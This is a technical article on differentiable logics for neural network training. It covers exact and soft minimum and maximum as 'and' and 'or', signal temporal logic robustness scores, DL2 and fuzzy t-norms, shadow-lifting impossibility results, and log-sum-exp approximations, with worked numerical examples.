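# Soft minimum and maximum as "and" and "or" in logic-based training losses

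## How a logical specification becomes a training loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight in the network and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on labelled examples, but engineers often know more than the examples show. For instance, a network that steers aircraft clear of each other must never give certain commands in certain positions, whether or not those positions appear in the data. An engineer can write such a requirement as a logical formula, called a specification.

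Gradient descent cannot train on a logical formula directly, because the formula is either true or false. A small change in the weights almost never changes its truth value, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. A differentiable logic is a rule that translates each formula into a function with gradients, so that the formula can serve as a training loss. The most direct rule gives every formula a numerical score and treats "and" as the minimum of the scores and "or" as the maximum. An exact minimum sends gradient to only one of the formulas it joins, so practitioners often replace it with a smooth approximation, called a "soft" minimum.

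### Scoring a specification

For example, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of garments in ten classes. Five classes count as clothing (T-shirt, pullover, dress, coat, shirt) and three as footwear (sandal, sneaker, ankle boot). For each picture, the network outputs ten numbers, called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest. The specification requires the true class's logit to be at least as large as every footwear logit on a picture of clothing, and at least as large as every clothing logit on a picture of footwear. A network that mistakes a coat for a shirt can still meet the specification, but one that mistakes a coat for a boot does not.

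Take a picture of a coat, class 4. The training data carry labels, so the program can pick the clothing half of the specification and ignore the rest. What remains is

y₄ ≥ y₅ and y₄ ≥ y₇ and y₄ ≥ y₉,

where classes 5, 7 and 9 are the sandal, the sneaker and the ankle boot. Each of these comparisons is an atom, the smallest unit of a formula, and its score is its margin, the left side minus the right. Suppose the coat logit is 4.0 and the footwear logits are 1.5, 3.2 and 4.6. The margins are 2.5, 0.8 and −0.6. The "and" takes the smallest, so the whole formula scores −0.6, and the loss is 0.6. The network rates the picture as more boot than coat, and the loss measures by how much.

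A second specification from the same paper also needs "or" and "not". A network takes a photograph of a die with three visible faces and outputs one logit per face. Opposite faces are never visible together, so the network should predict exactly one from each opposite pair. For one and six, the specification is "(one or six) and (not one or not six)". Let the score of each atom be its logit, and let "not" change the sign. If the network gives 2.0 to the one and 0.5 to the six, it predicts both. The first bracket scores max(2.0, 0.5) = 2.0, the second scores max(−2.0, −0.5) = −0.5, and the whole formula scores min(2.0, −0.5) = −0.5. The maximum in the second bracket selects the six, whose logit is only 0.5 above zero, rather than the one, whose logit would have to fall by 2.0.

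These rules were used in signal temporal logic (STL) before they were applied to classifiers. STL is a language for requirements on a signal over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". "Always" is an "and" over all moments, so it becomes a minimum over time, and "eventually" is an "or", so it becomes a maximum. The exact scores are still used. For example, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) scores "v is at least ε" as v − ε and combines such margins by exact minimum and maximum.

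### Which way the numbers run

From here on, higher scores are truer, a score of at least 0 means the formula is satisfied, and the loss is the negated score. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the opposite convention, because training minimises the loss. In the 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues, for example, lower values are truer, a formula holds when its value is at most 0, "and" is the maximum, and "or" is the minimum.

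Converting from a convention where lower is truer means negating every value and swapping minimum with maximum, since −max(u, v) = min(−u, −v). The coat formula's value, for example, changes from +0.6 to −0.6. Negation also reverses inequalities, so an upper bound on a conjunction becomes a lower bound, and a reader who forgets this will mistake a cautious estimate for an optimistic one.

### The exact score and the truth of the formula

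With exact minimum and maximum, the sign of the score shows whether the formula holds. Flinkow and colleagues prove this by induction, first for atomic formulas and then by showing that each connective preserves the property.

- An atom "s ≥ t" scores s − t, which is at least 0 exactly when s ≥ t.
- Suppose the claim holds for A and for B. The minimum of their scores is at least 0 exactly when both scores are, that is, when A and B both hold.
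- The maximum is at least 0 exactly when one of the scores is, that is, when A or B holds.
- "Not A" scores minus the score of A, which is at least 0 exactly when A scores at most 0.

The last step of the proof works only because the paper defines "not A" as true whenever A scores at most 0. When A scores exactly 0, both A and "not A" therefore count as satisfied, which classical logic forbids. For example, if the coat and boot logits tie at 4.0, "y₄ ≥ y₉" is true and its negation is classically false, yet both score 0. The paper's definition of implication also departs from classical logic. It scores "if A then B" as the score of B minus the score of A, and counts it as true when B scores at least as high as A. If A scores −1 and B scores −2, the implication fails, although classically a false premise makes it true. Writing "not A, or B" instead gives the classical implication.

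Work on temporal logic makes a weaker claim that leaves out scores of exactly 0. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states that a score above 0 implies satisfaction and a score below 0 implies violation. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) traces this result to Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. The result still holds under ordinary negation, which changes the sign of the score and so swaps the two implications.

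One common specification, "classification robustness", constantly produces a score of exactly 0. It requires the true class's logit to be at least as large as every logit, including itself. The comparison with itself always has margin 0, so the exact score can never rise above 0, however good the network is. Checking that the score is at least 0 still gives the right answer, but checking that it is strictly greater than 0 never confirms a pass. The simplest remedy is to leave out the comparison of the class with itself. For formulas built only from "≥", "and" and "or", such as the clothing example, no border problem arises and the equivalence is exact in the classical sense.

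### Why minimum and maximum are the natural choice

Many functions would fit the coat example, but the case for minimum and maximum comes from order theory. The minimum of a and b is their greatest lower bound, meaning the largest number that is no larger than either. The maximum is their least upper bound, the smallest number that is at least as large as both. A lattice is an ordered collection in which every pair of elements has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound.

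Logic has the same structure. "A and B" implies both A and B, so it sits below them in the order of implication. Any statement that implies both A and B also implies "A and B", so "A and B" is the highest statement below both. True and false form a lattice with two elements, and the real numbers form a lattice with many. The lattice semantics, which reads "and" as the exact minimum and "or" as the exact maximum, therefore keeps the familiar laws: order and grouping make no difference, and repeating a conjunct changes nothing. Fainekos and Pappas point out that "and" also distributes over "or", since any two numbers are comparable. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) checked the lattice laws for the exact version of the STL scores in the proof assistant Rocq.

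### The training objective

A margin describes the network's outputs at one input. It says nothing about how far the input can change before the outputs break the rule, and a specification usually has to hold for slightly altered pictures too. The logical loss is therefore evaluated at the worst input near each example. Write x̂ for a training picture, P for the ordinary prediction loss (usually cross-entropy, which penalises low confidence in the true class), and S(x) for the specification's score at input x. Training then looks for the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of

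P(x̂) + λ · max over x in B(x̂) of −S(x).

B(x̂) is a small cube around the original picture x̂. It contains every picture in which no pixel differs from x̂ by more than ε, which was 0.1 in the clothing experiment. All of these pictures keep the label of x̂.

The weight λ sets how much the specification counts against ordinary accuracy, and it is hard to choose. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) tried fifteen values for every combination of data, constraint and logic. The best values ranged from 0.4 to 10, accuracy rose and fell irregularly in between, and a bad choice could make a good logic look worse than a poor one. The 2026 experiments instead compute λ during training, as α times the length of the prediction loss's gradient divided by the length of the logical loss's gradient. With α = 0.5, the weighted logical gradient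 is always half as long as the prediction gradient. Multiplying all of a logic's scores by a constant therefore has no effect, which makes logics with different units easier to compare.

The maximum over the cube amounts to a "for all": every nearby picture must satisfy the formula. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) compared several logics and found that only the one based on minimum and maximum lets "for all" and "and" be swapped. Suppose two margins are 1 and 5 at one picture, and 5 and 1 at another. The smaller margin is 1 at both pictures, so the worst case is 1. Finding the worst value of each margin first, then taking the minimum, also gives 1. With addition as "and", the sum is 6 at both pictures, but the two worst margins add up to only 2. Under exact minimum, an engineer can therefore split a long specification into its parts and search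 for the worst input of each part separately.

### Finding the worst input

No formula yields the worst picture in the cube, so training programs search for it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The search holds the weights fixed and treats the pixels as the unknowns:

1. Start from a picture inside the cube.
2. Compute how the logical loss changes with each pixel.
3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
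4. Project the result back into the cube, by resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end pass the picture to the weight update.

Flinkow and colleagues used 20 steps and two restarts for Fashion-MNIST, and 30 steps and three restarts for the dice. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss at the picture the search found, and the cycle repeats.

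*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) takes conditions such as "x lies within ε of x̂" out of the formula and enforces them by projection whenever the permitted inputs form a convex set with a fast projection, such as a cube or a ball. The paper explains that leaving such a condition in the loss works badly because the distance term and the logit term differ in magnitude, and gradient methods greedily improve one and neglect the other.

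Skipping the search takes less computation but weakens the method. The 2023 comparison applied its constraints only to pictures already in the training set. The follow-up, *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024), concluded that a dataset may hold too few violations to learn from, and added the counterexamples that PGD finds. PGD may not find the worst input, so the computed loss can understate the true one. Only a formal verifier can establish that no violation exists.

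### Two other families: DL2 and fuzzy logics

DL2, the system of Fischer and colleagues, uses penalties instead of scores. A penalty is never negative, and 0 means satisfied. The comparison "t ≤ t′" has the penalty max(t − t′, 0). "And" adds penalties, and "or" multiplies them, since a product is 0 exactly when at least one factor is 0. DL2 has no separate translation for "not", so it moves each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, where "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes "t′ < t". A strict comparison has an extra fixed penalty when the two sides are equal. This removes the border problem, and Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is 0 if and only if the formula holds. On the coat picture, DL2 agrees with the exact score, because the penalties 0, 0 and 0.6 add up to 0.6. If the sneaker logit is raised to 4.3, however, the DL2 loss becomes 0.9 while the exact loss stays at 0.6. DL2 also gives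 every satisfied formula a loss of 0, whether it passes narrowly or by a wide margin. To line DL2 up with other logics, Ślusarz and colleagues flip its sign, which keeps "and" as a sum and turns "or" into minus the product.

Fuzzy logics place truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Their "and" is a t-norm, a function on that interval that gives the same result in any order or grouping, never falls when an input rises, and returns y when it combines 1 with y. The matching "or" is 1 − T(1 − x, 1 − y), where T is the t-norm, and the usual "not" in training work is 1 − x. The four common t-norms are Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager. Yager's has a parameter r. It equals Łukasiewicz's at r = 1 and approaches the minimum as r grows. Fuzzy logics have no standard way to score a comparison, so Flinkow and colleagues in 2024 gave "x ≤ y" the value 1 − max(x − y, 0)/(|x| + |y|). This measures relative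 error, so 21 ≤ 20 is as wrong as 21,000 ≤ 20,000, whereas under DL2 the second is a thousand times worse. The boot's lead over the coat, 0.6 in logits, becomes a loss of only about 0.07. Negation is a bigger problem, because the false statement 5 ≤ 3 gets the value 0.75 and its true negation gets only 0.25. The exact score gives the two statements −2 and 2.

| Translation | Range | Satisfied at | "and" | "or" | Loss |
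|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | all real numbers | 0 or more | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | −value |
| Exact score, lower is truer | all real numbers | 0 or less | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | value |
| DL2 | 0 and above | 0 | a + b | a · b | value |
| Gödel | 0 to 1 | 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − value |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 | 1 | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − value |
| Product | 0 to 1 | 1 | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − value |
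| Yager | 0 to 1 | 1 | max(0, 1 − ((1 − a)ʳ + (1 − b)ʳ)^(1/r)) | min(1, (aʳ + bʳ)^(1/r)) | 1 − value |

### How the field came together

The two oldest strands developed separately. Fuzzy logic goes back to Łukasiewicz and Gödel, and logicians had studied its laws for decades before anyone trained a network with it. Engineers who tested physical systems developed scores for temporal logic. Fainekos and Pappas considered the requirement that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals may both satisfy this requirement, one comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little noise would make it fail. A true-or-false verdict is the same for both, but Fainekos and Pappas's score can distinguish them because it replaces each atom with a signed distance. If a signal scores ε above 0, every signal that stays within ε of it also satisfies the requirement.

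DL2 brought logical losses to deep learning in 2019 as a general system for training and querying networks. Soon afterwards, Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a smooth "and" for STL, intended for gradient-based learning, and van Krieken and colleagues studied fuzzy connectives as losses. By then the logics differed in their range of values, which values meant "true" and which connectives they had. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) presented the DL2, fuzzy and STL translations in one notation. In 2023 Ślusarz and colleagues turned this into a common framework, with a single typed language for specifications and a separate interpretation for each logic. The language includes vectors, networks and "for all", which DL2 had handled outside its logic. Affeldt and colleagues later encoded the logics in Rocq, and in the process found and corrected errors in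 the published literature.

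## Deciding whether to replace exact minimum and maximum

If a conjunction joins three formulas with scores 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, its exact minimum is 0.2. A small rise in the first score raises the minimum by the same amount, but a small rise in either of the others has no effect. The gradient is therefore (1, 0, 0), so a training step optimizes only the first formula.

The same thing happens when several formulas fail. In the coat example with the sneaker logit at 4.3, the margins over the sandal, the sneaker and the boot are 2.5, −0.3 and −0.6. The network violates two comparisons, but a training step raises the coat logit, lowers the boot logit and does not change the sneaker logit. The sneaker comparison improves only because it shares the coat logit with the boot comparison.

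Nesting exact minimums and maximums still sends gradient to at most one input. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) call a function "single-passing" if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative, and they prove that any composition of single-passing functions is also single-passing. The full dice specification covers three pairs of opposite faces, and so six logits. With exact minimum and maximum, the program computes the scores of all six but sends gradient to only one.

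If two scores tie for smallest, the minimum has no derivative. Raising one of them alone leaves the minimum unchanged, but lowering it lowers the minimum by the same amount, so the slope is 0 in one direction and 1 in the other. The software still has to assign a gradient. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has one minimum function that splits the gradient evenly among tied entries and another that sends all of it to a single entry. Flinkow and colleagues use the even split when they compare soft connectives with the exact one.

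Exact minimum and maximum also have an advantage over many smoother functions, because the one operand that receives gradient has a derivative of 1. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of nested connectives. As van Krieken and colleagues point out, a product of ones neither shrinks nor explodes, whereas a long product of numbers below 1 soon approaches zero.

### What ordinary training already cures

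The gradient of the exact minimum changes direction abruptly whenever a different operand becomes the smallest. For example, if a conjunction's two scores are w and 1 − w for some weight w, their exact minimum is highest at w = 0.5. Gradient ascent from 0.45 with a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.55, where 1 − w is the smaller score, then back to 0.45, and so on indefinitely.

Smaller steps fix this oscillation. The theory of subgradient methods covers functions with kinks, and at a tie it allows any weighted average of the tied operands' gradients, so the software's choice among them does no harm. If the loss is convex, steps that shrink towards zero slowly enough lead to the minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so reaching a global minimum is no longer guaranteed, but shrinking steps still damp the oscillation. Optimisers with momentum also damp it, because they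 average recent gradients and so combine the gradients of operands that alternate as the minimum or maximum.

Raising two tied scores in turn is also as fast as raising them together when they depend on separate weights. Exact minimum raises one score by a full step and then the other, while an even split raises both by half a step each time, so the result is the same after two steps.

Mini-batches, the small random groups of examples used in each training step, spread the gradient further. The training objective averages the logical loss over pictures, and each picture has its own minimum. In a batch of coats, the boot may be the closest rival on some pictures and the sneaker on others, so the averaged gradient includes both comparisons. This remedy fails if the same comparison is the weakest on nearly every picture. It also fails if the minimum is taken over the batch itself, as happens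 when a program treats "for all pictures" as one long conjunction. Then a single picture, or pair of pictures, supplies the whole logical gradient. Van Krieken and colleagues add that this instance may be a legitimate exception to the rule. For example, if the rule is that all ravens are black, the minimum selects a raven that has been painted red.

None of these methods helps an operand that never becomes the smallest in an "and" or the largest in an "or". Van Krieken and colleagues give the example "(a or b) and (not a or c)", with fuzzy truth values where "not a" is 1 − a, starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first bracket has the value 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the gradient raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second bracket becomes the smaller one, and its larger term is "not a", so the gradient lowers a again. Neither b nor c receives any gradient, although a = 1 and c = 1 would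 make the formula completely true. From random starting values, gradient ascent found a global optimum in 88.8% of cases.

Shrinking the steps only brings a closer to 0.5, where the exact score has a true local maximum. If the score rose strictly with b and c, there could be no local maximum at these values, because raising b or c would always increase it. Rewriting the formula can also remove the local maximum. The same paper reports that gradient ascent with exact minimum and maximum always succeeds on "(a and b) or (c and not a)", which in classical logic is the same formula with b and c exchanged. An engineer who keeps the exact connectives should therefore check how the specification is written before blaming the optimiser.

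### Two definitions of shadow-lifting

In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) named the shadowing problem, in which improving one conjunct does not change the score of the conjunction. They called the remedy shadow-lifting. A conjunction is shadow-lifting if its derivative with respect to each operand is positive wherever all operands have the same nonzero score. Affeldt and colleagues also use this definition.

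Flinkow and colleagues require the connective to be differentiable and strictly increasing in every operand, whether or not the operands are equal. This requirement is stronger than the definition at ties, which does not cover scores such as 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0.

The smooth "and" that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for STL meets the definition of shadow-lifting at ties but is not strictly increasing. They show that it cannot be, because they also wanted, among other properties, a conjunction whose sign matches the truth of the formula and which scales with its operands. Together with shadow-lifting, these properties imply that if one score stays at −1 while the other rises from −1 without limit, the conjunction must first rise above −1 and then fall back towards it, even though the second score is still improving.

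This can happen at ordinary scores. With the parameter setting from their experiment, the derivatives for scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 are about 1.15, −0.04 and just below 0, so a training step would push the second score down. Flinkow and colleagues' comparison of logics nevertheless lists this connective as shadow-lifting, which is correct only under the definition at ties.

### Why no connective has every property

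Exact minimum is idempotent, meaning that "A and A" has the same score as A, and associative, meaning that grouping doesn't change the score. Varnai and Dimarogonas observed that no connective can have both properties and also be shadow-lifting. They gave this as a remark with an example, and later papers cite it as a theorem.

To prove the strict version, let f be idempotent, associative and strictly increasing in each operand, and take any two scores a and b.

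1. By associativity, f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b).
2. By idempotence, f(a, a) = a, so f(a, f(a, b)) = f(a, b).
3. A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice. Since f(a, ·) has the same value at f(a, b) and at b, it follows that f(a, b) = b.
4. The mirrored argument starts from f(f(a, b), b) = f(a, f(b, b)) = f(a, b) and gives f(a, b) = a.

So a = b for any two scores, which is impossible. The proof does not use derivatives, continuity or the order of the operands. It also uses no property specific to "and", so it rules out an ideal "or" too.

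The version at ties also assumes that f is differentiable where its operands are equal. Let its derivatives there be r for the first operand and s for the second, both positive. Differentiating f(a, f(a, b)) = f(a, b) with respect to b at a tie gives s² = s, so s = 1. Likewise, differentiating f(f(a, b), b) = f(a, b) with respect to a gives r = 1. But by idempotence, raising both operands by a small amount raises f by the same amount, so r + s = 1, which contradicts r = s = 1.

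The same paper also shows that a conjunction cannot be idempotent, smooth everywhere and correct in sign all at once. If one score is 0 and the other is positive, the conjunction lies on the border between true and false, so a continuous connective with the correct sign must equal 0 there. It therefore stays at 0 as either operand rises alone from the point (0, 0), and both derivatives at that point are 0. When both operands rise together to a small ε, a smooth function with zero derivatives changes by much less than ε, but idempotence requires it to reach ε. Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore let their own connective have kinks where two operands tie for smallest.

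Computer-checked proofs now support the positive side of the comparison. Affeldt and colleagues used Rocq to calculate the derivatives of three conjunctions at ties. When three operands all have the value v, each derivative is 1 for DL2's sum, v² for the product and 1/3 for the smooth STL connective. The STL case was by far the hardest. Raising one tied operand leaves the minimum unchanged, while lowering it creates a new minimum, so the proof needs a separate limit from each side. Those limits required L'Hôpital's rule, a standard method for limits of the form 0/0, which the team had to add to Rocq's analysis library.

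The 2020 paper works through the proof of shadow-lifting for negative scores and leaves the positive case to the reader, although Affeldt and colleagues say it proved only the positive case. The Rocq proof covers both cases.

### What the alternatives give up

A designer therefore has to choose which property to give up. The table compares five conjunctions with the exact minimum. For the product and Łukasiewicz connectives, the values 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 are degrees of truth. For the rest, they are margins, so all three formulas hold. The last row is the log-sum-exp connective of Flinkow and colleagues, a soft minimum that approaches the exact minimum as its hardness parameter grows.

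| "And" | Gradient at 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | no |
| DL2 sum | 0, 0, 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Product | 0.3, 0.2, 0.06 | no | yes | yes, above 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0, 0, 0 | no | yes | no |
| Smooth STL "and" of 2020, parameter 3 | 1.15, −0.04, about 0 | yes | no | at ties only |
| Log-sum-exp, hardness 5 | 0.62, 0.37, 0.01 | no | yes | yes, everywhere |

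The zeros in DL2's row come from its penalties, which are flat once a comparison holds. The sum passes the full gradient to every operand. If the margins were −0.2, −0.3 and 1.0, both failed comparisons would receive a gradient of 1 and the third would still receive none. Flinkow and colleagues argue that this flatness hurts the search for the worst input, because the search needs a slope to follow from a picture that satisfies the formula to a nearby one that does not. Under DL2's "or", the gradient of each operand is the product of the other penalties. With penalties of 0.1 and 4, the nearly satisfied operand has a gradient of 4 and the other 0.1. It is sensible to favor the operand closer to being satisfied, but the gradients shrink as the penalties do.

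The product "and" has a similar weakness. Each derivative is the product of the other values, so the gradient is weakest when the conjunction is furthest from true. If ten conjuncts all have the value 0.5, each receives a gradient of about 0.002. Van Krieken and colleagues consider this a poor way to learn and recommend taking the logarithm when the conjunction is the outermost operation. The derivative with respect to a value x is then 1/x, which gives 5, 3.3 and 1 in the earlier example, and the loss has the same form as cross-entropy.

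Łukasiewicz's "and" has zero gradient for most inputs. Its value is the sum of its n operands minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative, so the gradient is zero unless the operands average more than (n − 1)/n. For operands drawn uniformly at random, van Krieken and colleagues prove that the probability of a nonzero gradient is 1/n!, which is one half for two operands, one sixth for three, and less than one in three million for ten. On "(a and b) or (c and not a)", the Łukasiewicz connectives reached an optimum from about 83.5% of random starts, while the exact connectives always did.

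Giving up associativity also means that "A and B and C" can no longer be built from two-place conjunctions. Ślusarz and colleagues note that STL's designers had to introduce a separate conjunction for each number of operands. Without idempotence, repeating a requirement changes its score. Affeldt and colleagues regard that as acceptable in a specification language meant to distinguish stating something once from stating it twice.

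### What the early experiments found

Van Krieken and colleagues tested their analysis on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the training pictures. They used logical rules to train the network on the rest. In the "same" task, the network also learned to tell whether two pictures show the same digit, under rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, they are the same". In the "sum9" task, it learned to tell whether two digits add up to nine. Training on the labelled pictures alone gave a test accuracy of 95.2%.

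The experiments first replaced all the connectives at once, then one kind at a time, with the others fixed at settings that had worked well in earlier trials. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Connectives replaced | Task | Minimum and maximum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | same | 95.3 | 96.5 | 94.9 |
| All | sum9 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| Only "for all" | same | 86.6 | 96.3 | 78.2 |
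| Only "exists" | sum9 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| Only "and" and "or" | sum9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 97.0 |

The first four rows fit the theory. In those rows, "for all" was a conjunction over a batch of 64 digits. The exact minimum trains on only one instance in such a batch, and it did real damage there. The product's "for all" used the logarithm. The product's lead in the top two rows is hard to interpret because its runs gave the logical loss ten times the weight used for the other logics.

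The last row does not fit this pattern. The product connective passes gradient to every operand, yet it failed as badly as exact minimum and maximum, while Łukasiewicz's connectives, which are often flat, did best. The paper's explanation, that flat regions matter less when a connective has few operands, may account for Łukasiewicz's success but not for the product's failure. Single-operand gradients therefore cannot fully explain the results, and the other connectives in a formula evidently matter as much.

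These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best combination reached 98.0%, but its connectives no longer satisfied the usual logical laws, and other methods of the time did better with fewer labels.

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested a simulated robot that started midway between two small circular regions. Starting from any moment in the first six seconds, the robot had to visit both regions within the next four seconds, while using as little energy as possible. The learning algorithm, PI², tries random variations of the current controller and moves towards those that perform best, rather than following gradients of the score. In some runs, a feedback controller also guided the robot towards the regions. They compared the exact minimum, their own smooth connective and the arithmetic-geometric mean score of 2019, with 25 runs for each combination of score and guidance.

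| Score | Feasible solutions, no guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Smooth connective | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, the smooth connective satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the exact minimum. But without guidance, it found a feasible solution in only 15 of 25 runs, against 21 for the exact minimum. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that softening makes success more likely. The arithmetic-geometric mean is also shadow-lifting at ties, and it did worst. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the algorithm handles the mean's jumps badly and that the mean rewards large improvements in single conjuncts too much.

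PI² works by sampling, so the speed-up is evidence about exploration, and only weakly about backpropagation through a network. Flinkow and colleagues used backpropagation in their 2026 experiments, but the logics they compared differ in both score range and connectives, and they report that they could not separate the two effects.

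## Choosing the smooth formula

Five families of smooth formulas for "and" and "or" recur in the literature: log-sum-exp, log-sum-exp corrected for the number of operands, an average weighted towards the smallest or largest score, power sums and power means, and the piecewise exponential formula that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for STL. All of them approach the exact minimum and maximum as a hardness parameter grows. At finite hardness, some overestimate the exact value and others underestimate it, some depend on how the operands are grouped, and in two of them raising one operand's score can lower the conjunction's score.

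The operands are a₁ to aₙ, with smallest m and largest M, and log is the natural logarithm. The worked example is the conjunction of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, whose exact minimum is 0.2, at hardness p = 10. A connective is monotone if raising an operand never lowers the result. An "and" and an "or" are self-dual as a pair if changing the sign of every operand and of the result turns one into the other, as with exact minimum and maximum.

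### Log-sum-exp

The two forms are

"and": S = −(1/p) log Σ exp(−p aᵢ)

"or": S = (1/p) log Σ exp(p aᵢ).

In the "and", the smallest score has the largest exponential, so it dominates the sum. The example's exponentials are e⁻² = 0.1353, e⁻³ = 0.0498 and e⁻¹⁰ = 0.00005. They add up to 0.1852, whose logarithm is −1.686, and dividing by −10 gives 0.169.

The error bound takes three lines to prove. The largest term in the sum is exp(−pm), so the sum is at least exp(−pm) and at most n times that. Taking logarithms and dividing by −p, which reverses the inequalities, gives

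m − log(n)/p ≤ S ≤ m.

The shortfall reaches log(n)/p only when all the scores are equal. For three scores at p = 10, that limit is 0.110, and the shortfall in the example is 0.031. The same argument for "or" gives M ≤ S ≤ M + log(n)/p. Log-sum-exp therefore underestimates the minimum used for "and" and overestimates the maximum used for "or".

Differentiating the "and" brings down a factor of −p from the exponent, which cancels the −1/p in front:

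∂S/∂aᵢ = wᵢ = exp(−p aᵢ) / Σ exp(−p aⱼ).

These weights are positive and add up to 1. In the example they are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0002, so the weakest conjunct gets most of the gradient, the second gets a substantial share, and the third gets almost nothing. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) uses the same "and", but its printed gradient lacks the minus signs in the exponents. In the example, the printed version would give 99.9% of the gradient to the highest score, 1.0. Automatic differentiation avoids this mistake because it works from the formula for "and", but anyone who codes the gradient by hand from the paper will give the most weight to the strongest conjunct instead of the weakest.

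Log-sum-exp is strictly monotone because every weight is positive. It is also associative, because the "and" can be written as exp(−pS) = Σ exp(−p aᵢ), which is addition on another scale. The pair is self-dual because negating the inputs to the "or" and then negating its result gives the "and". Flinkow and colleagues chose this pair for their logic because it keeps all the algebraic properties of minimum and maximum that matter to them except idempotence.

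At p = 10, a margin of −9 produces e⁹⁰, which is too large for single-precision arithmetic. A program can avoid this overflow by subtracting m from all the scores first and adding it back at the end, since adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result. The largest exponential is then e⁰ = 1.

### Correcting for the number of operands

Mean-corrected log-sum-exp divides the sum by n before taking the logarithm:

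"and": S = −(1/p) log((1/n) Σ exp(−p aᵢ))

"or": S = (1/p) log((1/n) Σ exp(p aᵢ)).

Dividing the sum by n raises the "and" by log(n)/p and lowers the "or" by the same amount. The "and" in the example rises from 0.169 to 0.279. The bounds become m ≤ S ≤ m + log(n)/p for "and" and M − log(n)/p ≤ S ≤ M for "or", so the "and" now errs above the minimum instead of below it, and the "or" errs below the maximum instead of above it. Both connectives are now idempotent, meaning that they return the common value when all operands are equal.

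*logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) needed the correction because it works with logarithms of fuzzy truth values. A truth value of at most 1 has a logarithm of at most 0, and plain log-sum-exp can exceed that limit. For example, at p = 1 it combines two disjuncts with log truth −0.01 into 0.68, which corresponds to a truth value of almost 2. The corrected "or" returns −0.01.

The correction is a constant, so it leaves the gradient of plain log-sum-exp unchanged. If the softened "and" is the outermost operation and the number of operands is fixed, the two formulas train the network identically. The correction matters when the result enters another connective or is compared with 0. Scores of −0.05, 1 and 1 give a corrected "and" of 0.06 at p = 10, which looks like a pass although the first operand fails.

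The corrected formula is still monotone and self-dual, but it is no longer associative. Combining all three scores of the example at once gives 0.279. Combining 0.2 with 0.3 first and then adding 1.0 gives 0.307, while combining 0.3 with 1.0 first and then adding 0.2 gives 0.252. Each pairing corrects for two operands, so a score that enters later carries more weight.

*Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) combines plain log-sum-exp for the minimum with the corrected form for the maximum, so both err downwards. Its controllers must keep a robot inside a safe region, and the soft minimum replaces the separate constraints for each predicted time step with a single smooth one that never overstates safety. This mixed pair is not self-dual, because changing signs turns the plain "and" into the plain "or", which errs upwards.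 Every "not" in a specification must therefore be moved down to the atoms before the pair applies.

The gradient of log-sum-exp is a weighted average of the operands' gradients, so it is never longer than the longest of them. Rabiee and Hoagg also warn that a high hardness makes the gradient large where the exact minimum has a kink, but this cannot happen with log-sum-exp. Increasing p instead increases the curvature, because the weight passes from one operand to another over a narrower range of scores.

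### The softmax-weighted average

Instead of using the weights wᵢ only as a gradient, one can use them to average the scores:

"and": S = Σ wᵢ aᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−p aᵢ)

"or": S = Σ wᵢ aᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(p aᵢ).

The example gives 0.731 × 0.2 + 0.269 × 0.3 + 0.0002 × 1.0 = 0.227. This is closer to the true minimum than what either version of log-sum-exp gives for these scores at p = 10.

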